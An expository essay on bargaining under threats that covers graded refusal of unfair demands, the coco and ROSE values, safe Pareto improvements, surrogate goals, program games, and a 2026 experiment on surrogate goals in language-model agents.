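People also refuse bad offers more often than good ones, but they refuse more often than this rule requires. Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which people accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 27% of $2 offers, so proposers who offered $3 averaged only $3.15. He suggests that refusing this often may make sense when some responders accept almost anything. If more than about 7% of agents in B's position always accepted, A would gain by demanding (60, 20) from everyone, even if the rest accepted only 82% of the time. As the share of agents who always accept grows, the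 others have to refuse more often.

### When the other side is honestly mistaken

If A sincerely believes that (60, 20) is fair, B's refusals waste about one deal in six for no good reason. Yudkowsky's earlier post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests that two agents may be able to waste less if they can discuss other deals. His principle is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the fair one. B could then agree to a deal worth 49 to A and 20 to B. That deal isn't efficient, but it is better for B than an 82% chance of (60, 20), and A still gains nothing from a self-serving idea of fairness.

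In the discussion of that post, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each agent what the other thinks it deserves. B thinks A deserves 50, and A thinks B deserves 20, so the result would be (50, 20), the limit that Stastny and colleagues derived. A commenter objected that A would then get 50 whether it claimed B deserved 20 or 25, so it could hurt B without losing anything. Taking one more point from A means it can no longer do so.

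Both versions are designed to give up some efficiency. Yudkowsky cites a proof by Armstrong that no bargaining solution can always reach the Pareto frontier while giving agents no reason to lie about their utilities.

Neither version includes a way to decide what is fair, and a greedy agent can use the same method. B could announce that only the egalitarian deal, (33.3, 33.3), is fair, and refuse anything else often enough to make A offer it. A can defend itself by treating the announcement as another unfair demand. If A thinks (50, 25) is fair, it should agree to B's terms less than 75% of the time, so that B averages less than 25.

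### When the other side doesn't know the policy

Refusing an unfair demand affects A's behaviour only if A can predict the refusal or learn from it. If A knows nothing about B and will never meet B again, B loses 3.6 points on average, and gains nothing, by accepting (60, 20) only 82% of the time instead of always.

B may still gain if enough of the agents it meets know its policy. Suppose that a share $s$ of them know it and make whichever proposal pays best, while the rest always demand (60, 20). With graded refusal, B averages

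$$25s + 16.4(1 - s).$$

If $s$ is above about 42%, this is more than the 20 B would get by always accepting. If B refused every unfair demand, at least 80% of the agents would have to know its policy for B to break even.

Publishing the policy helps, but B also has to follow it. When the random draw comes up "refuse", B could still get 20 by accepting, so a purely self-interested B would be tempted to ignore the draw. If A expects this, it will make the demand.

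*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried the method in a pay review. He told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but that the probability would fall to 90% for an average rating and 70% for a below-average one. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll, though the employee had offered to use a random number that the boss could check. Software agents could easily take this precaution. The employee worked in financial risk analysis, and a commenter warned that colleagues elsewhere might see the tactic as a nasty game.

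### When the other side has already committed itself

Suppose A's owner has sent a program that can only demand (60, 20). B can't change this demand, so accepting looks like the best choice. But if B always accepts demands from such programs, owners will send them.

Yudkowsky proposes that B treat the program like any other agent making the same demand. A's owner then averages 49.2 with the committed program and could have got 50 with a flexible one. Yudkowsky makes an exception for unfairness that nobody designed. For example, a farmer should accept a poor harvest, because refusing it won't make the field yield more.

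This argument works only if A's owner responds to B's policy. In the comments on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024), one critic points out that B wants a policy that ignores A's commitments, and A wants one that ignores B's refusals, each so that the other will adapt. If both choose such policies, they lose some of their deals, and graded refusal doesn't determine who should adapt. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived his proposal from a formal theory of rational choice.

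Repeated offers create another loophole. Suppose A demands (60, 20) and offers (50, 25) if B refuses. If B judges each offer separately, A averages

$$0.82 \times 60 + 0.18 \times 50 = 58.2.$$

To close the loophole, B has to count an early unfair demand against A's later offers, or delay its random decision until A's final offer. But A may have a good reason to improve its offer, such as learning that its alternatives are worse than it thought. B often can't tell an honest change of mind from a tactic, so it will sometimes refuse a fair deal it should have accepted.

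### Answering threats

B can use the same approach to decide how often to give in to a coercive threat. As we found earlier, A's threat to impose (−5, −20) unless B accepts (60, 20) leaves A better off only if B gives in more than about 85% of the time. B can give in slightly more often than to a plain demand, because A loses 5 points whenever it carries out the threat. If B gives in 84% of the time, A averages 49.6 and B averages 13.6.

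If A can predict B's policy, never giving in would deter the threat just as well. The advantage of sometimes giving in appears when A makes the threat anyway, because B then avoids most of the harm. But the remaining risk can be serious. If A could cost B 200 points, B would average −15.2 by giving in 84% of the time, although the threat still wouldn't pay for A. Graded refusal limits what A can gain, but it doesn't limit what B can lose. (Safe Pareto improvements aim to reduce this kind of damage.)

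The calculation also assumes that A carries out its threat when B refuses. If A can drop a refused threat without penalty, B would have to refuse every threat, or sometimes refuse the fair deal after being threatened, so that A gains nothing by threatening. B also has to consider other agents that might threaten it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that the strongest effect of giving in is to encourage others to make threats.

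An agent that never gives in to threats needs to recognise them. A homeowner who stopped paying the mortgage and dismissed the bank's warnings as threats would lose the house, because the bank would want to repossess it even if the warnings had no effect.

Refusing an unfair offer can look like a threat, since the responder gives up money to stop the proposer from getting any. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, a discussion from July 2026, asks how an agent can refuse unfair offers and also expect others to ignore threats. Several participants answer that distinguishing a refusal from a threat requires a default outcome or a standard of fairness from outside the game.

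The working test for coercion uses having no dealings with the other side as its default. If B refuses (60, 20), A gets nothing, just as it would if they had never met, so B's policy is hard bargaining rather than coercion. But the test doesn't show that B's idea of fairness is right, since an agent that refused any offer below $9 out of $10 would also pass the test.

### The coco value

Graded refusal starts from a deal the agent thinks is fair, and threats can change which deal that is. They clearly do so in the coco ("cooperative-competitive") value, a solution for two agents that can pay each other.

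Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, split any such game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both agents get the average of their two payoffs, so they want the same thing. In the competitive part, one agent gains exactly what the other loses. Let $M$ be the largest total that the agents can create together. Let $v$ be the value of the contest in which A tries to make $u_A - u_B$ as large as possible and B tries to make it as small as possible, which is the difference A can guarantee whatever B does. The coco value gives A and B

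$$\tfrac{1}{2}M + \tfrac{1}{2}v \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}M - \tfrac{1}{2}v.$$

Kalai and Kalai give a small example in which only one player has a choice. If she does nothing, both get $0. If she sacrifices $1, the other player gains $3, so the largest total is $2. In the contest over the difference, she would do nothing, so $v$ is zero and each player should end up with $1. She therefore makes the sacrifice, and the other player pays her $2.

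With payments, A and B can create a total of 80. If a deal needs both signatures and neither can hurt the other, $v$ is zero and each gets 40. If A can impose payoffs of −5 on itself and −20 on B, it can guarantee a difference of 15, so the split becomes 47.5 to A and 32.5 to B. They can reach this split if A takes all the X, B takes all the Y, and A pays B 12.5. Nash's variable-threat solution gives the same split when the agents can pay each other one for one.

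*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) shows that the coco value can be computed in time that grows only as a polynomial in the size of the game. Kalai and Kalai also extend it to some games with private information, but only if the agents can check that information afterwards. They could check a weather forecast, for example, but not how much someone enjoys a painting. For larger groups, Kohlberg and Neyman's *Cooperative strategic games* (2021) gives a formula for a value that agrees with the coco value when there are only two players.

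The main objection is that the coco value rewards agents for finding worse ways to hurt each other. If A could make B lose 100 points instead of 20, while still losing only 5 itself, A would get 87.5 and B would get −7.5, so B would be giving up points just to avoid being harmed. As *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* points out, an agent that gains a costless way to do $1,000 of harm can expect a payment of $500 for not using it.

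The same essay traces the problem to one of Kalai and Kalai's axioms, that having more options never lowers an agent's payoff. In the game of chicken, a driver whose car was built without a steering wheel can only go straight, so a sensible opponent swerves. If the driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask that they take turns swerving, which lowers the driver's payoff. It may be right to make way for someone who has no choice, but that is no reason to reward someone who chooses to be dangerous.

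The agents could instead use a disagreement point that both would want to carry out if talks failed. A gains nothing by giving up 5 points to hurt B, so the disagreement point would be (0, 0) and the split would return to 40–40. But many games have several such points, and the agents may disagree about which to use.

### The ROSE value

Diffractor, who wrote that essay under a pseudonym, later proposed the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It measures an agent's bargaining strength by how much the agent could take if it moved first against an opponent that simply looks after itself, instead of by a contest over who can hurt whom.

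Suppose A moves first and chooses $a$. B would normally respond with whatever is best for B. A can instead pay B just enough to choose the response that creates the largest total, and keep the rest. The most that A can get in this way is

$$S_A = \max_a\,\bigl[\,\max_b\,(u_A + u_B) - \max_b\,u_B\,\bigr],$$

where $b$ is B's response. $S_B$ is the same quantity with the roles reversed. The ROSE value gives A $\tfrac{1}{2}M + \tfrac{1}{2}(S_A - S_B)$ and B the rest of $M$. This is what each would get on average if a coin toss decided who moved first.

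If A could take 20 points from B no matter what B did, both terms in the formula for $S_A$ would fall by 20 and $S_A$ would stay the same. A therefore gains nothing from being able to harm B unconditionally.

A threat is conditional, because A does the harm only if B refuses. The table compares the two values for threats of this kind. In the table, contracts can split the 80 in any way that leaves neither side with less than zero, and carrying out each threat would lower A's payoff by 5.

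| B's other offer | Harm that A threatens | Coco value | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | (40, 40) | (40, 40) |
| none | 20 | (47.5, 32.5) | (40, 40) |
| none | 100 | (87.5, −7.5) | (40, 40) |
| worth 20 | none | (30, 50) | (30, 50) |
| worth 20 | 20 | (37.5, 42.5) | (40, 40) |
| worth 20 | 100 | (77.5, 2.5) | (40, 40) |

When B has no other offer, A could take all 80 by moving first, so a threat adds nothing. When B has another offer worth 20, A can take at most 60 without a threat. The threat cancels the value of B's offer and gains A 10 points. The smaller threat gains A slightly more under the ROSE value than under the coco value, because the ROSE value does not depend on what A would lose by carrying it out. But making the threat more severe does not increase A's gain.

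Diffractor proves that the ROSE value is efficient and gives each agent at least what it could guarantee on its own. Small changes in payoffs change the value only slightly, and no agent gets more than the largest payoff the game offers it. This last property limits what an agent can gain from conditional threats, but only weakly if contracts can make B pay extra to be left alone. A could then use the threat of 20 to demand 100 when it moved first, and the ROSE value with no other offer would be (50, 30). Diffractor acknowledges that the ROSE value doesn't fully solve the problem of conditional threats.

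The idea also applies when the agents can't pay each other. On the original X and Y frontier, it gives (35, 32.5). Adding A's threat of (−5, −20) leaves this point unchanged but moves the Nash solution from (50, 25) to (60, 20). Diffractor finds that such a point is always at least as good for both agents as tossing a coin to decide who gets their ideal deal. Here the coin toss would average (35, 25), the same as the even split.

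Without payments, however, some games have several ROSE solutions. If B valued a unit of X at 1 and a unit of Y at 4, there would be three, at about (35, 44.2), (60, 40) and (63.8, 25). A would argue for the last and B for the first, so they could follow the same rule and still disagree about which solution to choose. Diffractor suggests bargaining again over that choice, in the hope that each round narrows the gap, but hasn't proved that it would.

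## How to make failed bargaining less harmful

Two agents will sometimes fail to agree. If one of them has made a threat, the failure can leave both worse off than if they had never met. The people who send the agents may be able to limit this damage in advance, even if they can't prevent the failure.

To make failed bargaining less harmful, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) suggest in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* that people who delegate their bargaining could change their delegates' instructions. Under the new instructions, every side does at least as well as it would have under the old ones, whatever the delegates would have done. People can make this change without predicting how the talks will go or agreeing on what is fair.

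### Two countries and a desert

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main example, Aliceland and Bobbesia both want an empty desert where geologists have found oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts. The commission decides whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country has an army, it invades the other, and the utilities are 5 for the invader and −5 for its victim. Otherwise the utilities are as follows, with Aliceland's first:

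| Who demands the desert | Both have armies | Neither has an army | Utilities in the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so both arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a devastating war.

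The parliaments can avoid this by giving their commissions new instructions. Neither commission may raise an army, so each can either send its leader to demand the desert or leave the desert alone. Each commission must also treat a clash between the two leaders as if it were a war, with a utility of −3. A parliament could arrange this by paying its commission according to the last column of the table.

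The commissions now face the same numbers as they did with armies, so they should make the same choices. If both would have demanded the desert and started a war, both now send their leaders, which is worth 1 to each country instead of −3. In the other three cases, nothing changes.

Suppose each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, as it would in the game's only symmetric equilibrium. Under the old instructions, war breaks out one time in 16 and each country's average payoff is 0.75. Under the new instructions, the average rises to 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds to prefer the new instructions, because neither country does worse under them in any of the four cases.

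Each parliament has to make its new instructions conditional on the other's. Otherwise, Bobbesia could keep its army and invade an unarmed Aliceland.

### What makes the improvement safe

Let $\Gamma$ be the original game and $\Gamma^s$ the game in the new instructions, which may allow fewer actions and assign different utilities to the outcomes. Let $\Pi(\Gamma)$ be the outcome that the delegates reach when they play $\Gamma$. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if, for every party $i$,

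$$u_i(\Pi(\Gamma^s)) \geq u_i(\Pi(\Gamma)) \quad \text{with certainty.}$$

Here $u_i$ is the party's own utility, not the one it assigns to its delegate. The improvement is strict if at least one party also has some chance of doing better.

To prove that a change is safe, we need to know how the delegates' behaviour in one game relates to their behaviour in the other. Oesterheld and Conitzer call such a relation an outcome correspondence. It is a rule $\Phi$ that lists, for each outcome of the original game, the outcomes that the delegates might reach in the new game instead:

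$$\Pi(\Gamma^s) \in \Phi(\Pi(\Gamma)).$$

In the desert example, the correspondence $\Phi$ links war to a clash between leaders. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a change is a safe Pareto improvement exactly when there is a correspondence in which every new outcome is at least as good for every party as the one it replaces.

The correspondences follow from two assumptions. The first is that delegates never choose an action when another would be better whatever the other side does, and that removing such worse actions doesn't affect their play. The second is that, once those actions are gone, delegates play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the utilities.

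The assumption about names is easier to doubt. A commission might be bolder about sending a leader than an army, even if its contract penalises both kinds of clash equally. Suppose neither commission would have demanded the desert with an army, but Aliceland's now sends its leader. Bobbesia then gets 0 instead of 1, so the change wasn't safe. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names can matter. They reply that any relevant context should be part of the game's description, but their model leaves such context out.

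Finding an improvement can also be hard. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a game has a safe Pareto improvement is NP-complete, even with only two players. A computer can quickly check a proposed improvement, but no known method finds one quickly in every game. The result covers improvements that follow from the two assumptions, in games given as a full table of payoffs. A program can quickly remove the actions that delegates would never choose. It then has to search the original game for a copy of the remaining game with outcomes at least as good for everyone, and the number of possible matches grows very fast with the number of remaining actions.

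The problem becomes much easier if the delegates choose between meaningless tokens, and the parties decide in advance which outcome, or lottery over outcomes, each combination of tokens stands for. A program then only has to check whether the delegates might reach an inefficient outcome. If so, the parties can replace that outcome with a better one and keep the others.

### Surrogate goals

Sometimes one side can make such a change alone. Suppose again that A threatens to give up 5 points to make B lose 20 unless B accepts (60, 20). B's owner can give B's agent the extra goal of stopping A from throwing away 5 of its own points, and have the agent take that prospect as seriously as the original threat. A can then threaten to throw away 5 points instead of harming B, and B's agent is just as likely to give in.

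This extra goal is called a surrogate goal because it stands in for something B's owner really cares about. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently.

| | A threatens to harm B | A threatens to burn points |
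|---|---|---|
| B gives in | (60, 20) | (60, 20) |
| B refuses and A carries out the threat | (−5, −20) | (−5, 0) |
| Average if B gives in 84% of the time | (49.6, 13.6) | (49.6, 16.8) |

A does equally well with either threat, while B avoids the harm if the talks fail. Failure then wastes 5 points instead of 25.

Since A has no reason to prefer the harmless threat, B's owner may need to give it a reason. If B's agent treats burning 4.5 points as seriously as spending 5, A's average rises slightly, to 49.68. Alternatively, B's agent could give in less often to threats of real harm.

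B's owner could instead order the agent never to give in. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that clearly leaves it worse off. A surrogate goal leaves A no worse off, so A has no such reason to resist it. With a surrogate goal, B's owner also doesn't need to work out how often A will make threats or how often the agent should yield.

### Programs that read each other's code

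When both sides have to change their strategies, each needs a reason to do so. Game theorists have studied this problem for programs that can read each other's code before they act. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both sides can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Neither side gains by switching programs, because the other side's program would then defect.

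Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the parties can reach any safe Pareto improvement through an equilibrium of this kind, provided the old instructions give each side at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it. But there may be many such equilibria, and the two sides could aim for different ones.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) assumes that each side picks the program that is best given its own beliefs about the other's program. Those beliefs may be wrong, and the paper doesn't assume that the sides have found an equilibrium together. In its example, two people's assistants choose a time for a meeting. The utilities are (3, 1) if both choose slot 1, (1, 3) if both choose slot 2 and (1, 1) if both choose slot 3. If each assistant expects the other to give way, the first insists on slot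 1 and the second on slot 2, so the meeting never happens and both get nothing.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a renegotiation step, which works like this:

1. The programs work out what would happen if both followed their original strategies.
2. If that outcome is inefficient, each program lists other outcomes that it would accept, all at least as good for both sides. Its list can depend on how the other program chooses its own.
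3. If the lists overlap, a fixed rule picks one of the best outcomes in the overlap.
4. If they don't, both programs follow their original strategies.

The main result is that, under certain assumptions, each side gets at least as much as it would in its least preferred efficient outcome. In the meeting example, the efficient outcomes are (3, 1) and (1, 3), so each side is guaranteed at least 1, which slot 3 would provide.

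In the X and Y example, each side's least preferred efficient outcome gives it 0. Suppose the talks break down and both agents carry out the threats we considered earlier, which leaves them with (−50, −25). A can safely add to its list every outcome that gives B exactly 0 and A at least 0. B can add every outcome that gives A exactly 0 and B at least 0. The only outcome on both lists is (0, 0), so the guarantee spares them the losses from the threats but doesn't get them a deal.

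A doesn't offer more, because a generous fallback would reward B for letting the talks fail. If A's list included an outcome worth 15 to B, B would have less reason to accept a deal worth 10. If the fallback is worth 0 to B, B gets no more from failed talks than it would get by conceding everything.

More rounds of renegotiation don't necessarily help. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that two sides can end up barely above the guaranteed level, even if every round must leave both better off than the last. This can happen when each side expects the other to concede almost everything eventually, so both offer as little as they can.

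The guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The sides know each other's payoffs, can read each other's programs and choose their programs at the same time.
- Neither expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding these fallback outcomes to its list.
- If adding an outcome makes no difference to a side's expected utility, it adds the outcome.
- Both use the same rule for choosing from the overlap, and adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone never makes anyone worse off under that rule.

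The assumption about punishment has turned out to be a weak point. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk writes that the method needs reworking. A program that follows it offers the fallback to any opponent that renegotiates, however aggressively, so the opponent has little to lose by shortening its own list to the outcomes it likes best. A seemingly simple repair is to make the offer conditional on the opponent not doing this, but the Center has yet to confirm that this works formally, so the guarantee isn't settled.

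### A test with language models

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can treat a harmless threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo presses a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version, ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about his restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The model then decides whether to give in.

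The researchers compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** They explained surrogate goals to the model and asked it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** They trained the model to respond to each surrogate threat as it, or a stronger model, had responded to the matching ordinary threat.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** One request to the model asks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat. If it does, another asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat. A final request asks for a decision on the rewritten version, without mentioning surrogate goals.
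- **Scaffolding with a fine-tuned translator.** This uses the same steps, but with a model trained to do the rewriting.

Scaffolding detects a harmless threat and rewrites it as an ordinary one before the model decides how to respond. If the scaffolding does both perfectly, the model must respond the same way it would to an ordinary threat.

Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 decisions per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for another reason, such as a bush fire or an art installation. In these scenarios, the model should behave as it did before it had the surrogate goal, because the goal is supposed to affect its behavior only when somebody makes a threat.

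| Method | Match between responses to the two kinds of threat | Change in behaviour when nobody made a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | closest | about 9% |
| Three-step scaffolding | close second | 1–5% |
| Prompting, with reasoning before the answer | much worse | just over 5% |
| Prompting, without reasoning | much worse | more than 10% |

Scaffolding seems the best overall choice, since it matched the responses almost as well as fine-tuning did and had smaller side effects. It also had little or no effect on scores in tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Prompting lowered some of Claude 3 Opus's scores, apparently because the model refused more questions, but not GPT-4's.

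Oesterheld and colleagues used old models, with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from November 2023 and Claude 3 Opus from early 2024, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 also refused to rewrite so many threats that its scaffolding results cover just 55 of the 101 scenarios. Newer models might follow a simple prompt much better, so the ranking of the methods may not hold for them.

The researchers also had to adjust the models' ordinary behaviour before testing. Some models tended never to give in, so they would trivially have responded the same way to both kinds of threat. Others gave in to pointless threats as often as to real ones. The prompts therefore encouraged more varied responses and told the models to ignore pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

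A larger gap is that nobody in the experiment chose which threat to make. The results show that an agent can respond to the two kinds of threat in nearly the same way, but not that a threatener would switch to the harmless one. The agent also had only two choices. With more choices, it might answer a threatened smear campaign with advertisements of its own, but a threat to burn money has no obvious equivalent response.

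### Whether the other side believes it

A surrogate goal protects B only if A believes that B's agent has it. If A suspects that the agent does not care about burned points, A will threaten real harm instead.

In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) argue that it is hard to prove that a delegate's goals have been altered. An outsider would need to see in detail how the delegate makes decisions, which is impossible when people make the decisions in their heads. They propose promises that others can check afterwards by watching what happens.

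The simplest way to make failed bargaining less harmful is to promise not to do something. In one example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and Alice is a lawyer who can hide loopholes in it. Bob therefore insists on a simple contract, which limits the loopholes but is less useful to both. If Alice promises in front of their friends to leave out loopholes, and would be ashamed to break her word, Bob no longer needs the simple contract. They still have to bargain over how much each gets, but every combination of demands is now worth one more point to each of them.

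Another kind of promise uses tokens. Suppose two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway, and each can claim it by announcement or with its navy. If both make announcements, each gets a utility of 2. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and each gets −10.

The countries could instead write their choices on paper, reveal them together and then carry out an agreed lottery over real actions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld choose lotteries that turn a utility of $v$ into $0.6v + 2$. The result (5, 0) becomes (5, 2), and (−10, −10) becomes (−4, −4). Since this only rescales their utilities, the countries should choose as they would have before. Neither does worse in any case, and the extra value comes from options they would otherwise have left unused, such as letting one country claim the whole seaway.

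This method doesn't require anyone to change their goals, but there has to be a real risk of war. If both countries write "navy", they toss a coin to decide between war and joint control. If they replaced the war with something harmless, they would have less to fear from sending the navy and might choose differently.

Even if B can prove that its agent has a surrogate goal, a careless or badly informed A might ignore it and threaten real harm. B is then no worse off than without the surrogate goal, provided its agent responds to real threats as it did before. But suppose B's owner made the agent yield to real threats only 70% of the time, instead of 84%, to encourage A to use the harmless threat. If A still threatens real harm, B averages 8 points instead of 13.6.

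### Whether safer failures lead to tougher bargaining

People may take more risks when they have insurance, and B's owner might likewise demand more if a breakdown no longer hurts. A would then be better off keeping the real threat than accepting the harmless one. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that could reassure A.

The first condition is that B's demands must not depend on whether A goes along with the surrogate goal. The second is stricter: B must demand only what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that A wouldn't go along. Suppose B would have demanded 50% of the gains in that case, but demands 60% whatever A does because it expects A to use the harmless threat. B then meets the first condition but not the second. The Center hasn't settled whether the stricter condition is necessary.

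The order of steps may therefore matter. If B's owner adds the surrogate goal first and then lets the agent decide what to demand, the agent has reason to avoid surrogate threats and no reason to inflate its demands. If the owner sets the demands first, knowing that the surrogate goal will follow, the owner has less to fear from setting them too high. The Center also worries that developers could accidentally rule out surrogate goals, for instance with a blanket ban on an AI system changing its goals without human approval.

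A's incentives could change too. Someone who would hesitate to damage B's business, because it is illegal or cruel, might be willing to burn their own money. If B's agent gave in to such people, it would lose real points to avoid a harm they would never have caused. The Center's definition partly deals with this by comparing surrogate threats with equally credible real ones, but B's agent would still have to judge whether A would have carried out the original threat, which may be difficult.

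A safe Pareto improvement is safe only relative to what the parties would otherwise have done. If B's agent would have yielded to 84% of threats, a surrogate goal makes that policy less harmful, but B might still do better with a different rate or a different policy altogether.

The change doesn't make the division fair either. If A could get (60, 20) by threatening harm, it can get (60, 20) by threatening to burn its points. The Center counts this as an advantage, because agents can adopt the change without agreeing on what is fair and without giving up bargaining power. B might disagree, because it gets 5 points less than in the Nash solution.

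B can combine a surrogate goal with graded refusal, which keeps A from gaining by its threats. This helps most when the threatened harm is severe. For example, when A could make B lose 200 points, graded refusal alone left B with an average of −15.2. If A threatened to burn 5 points instead, B would average 16.8, and A would still do better by offering (50, 25).
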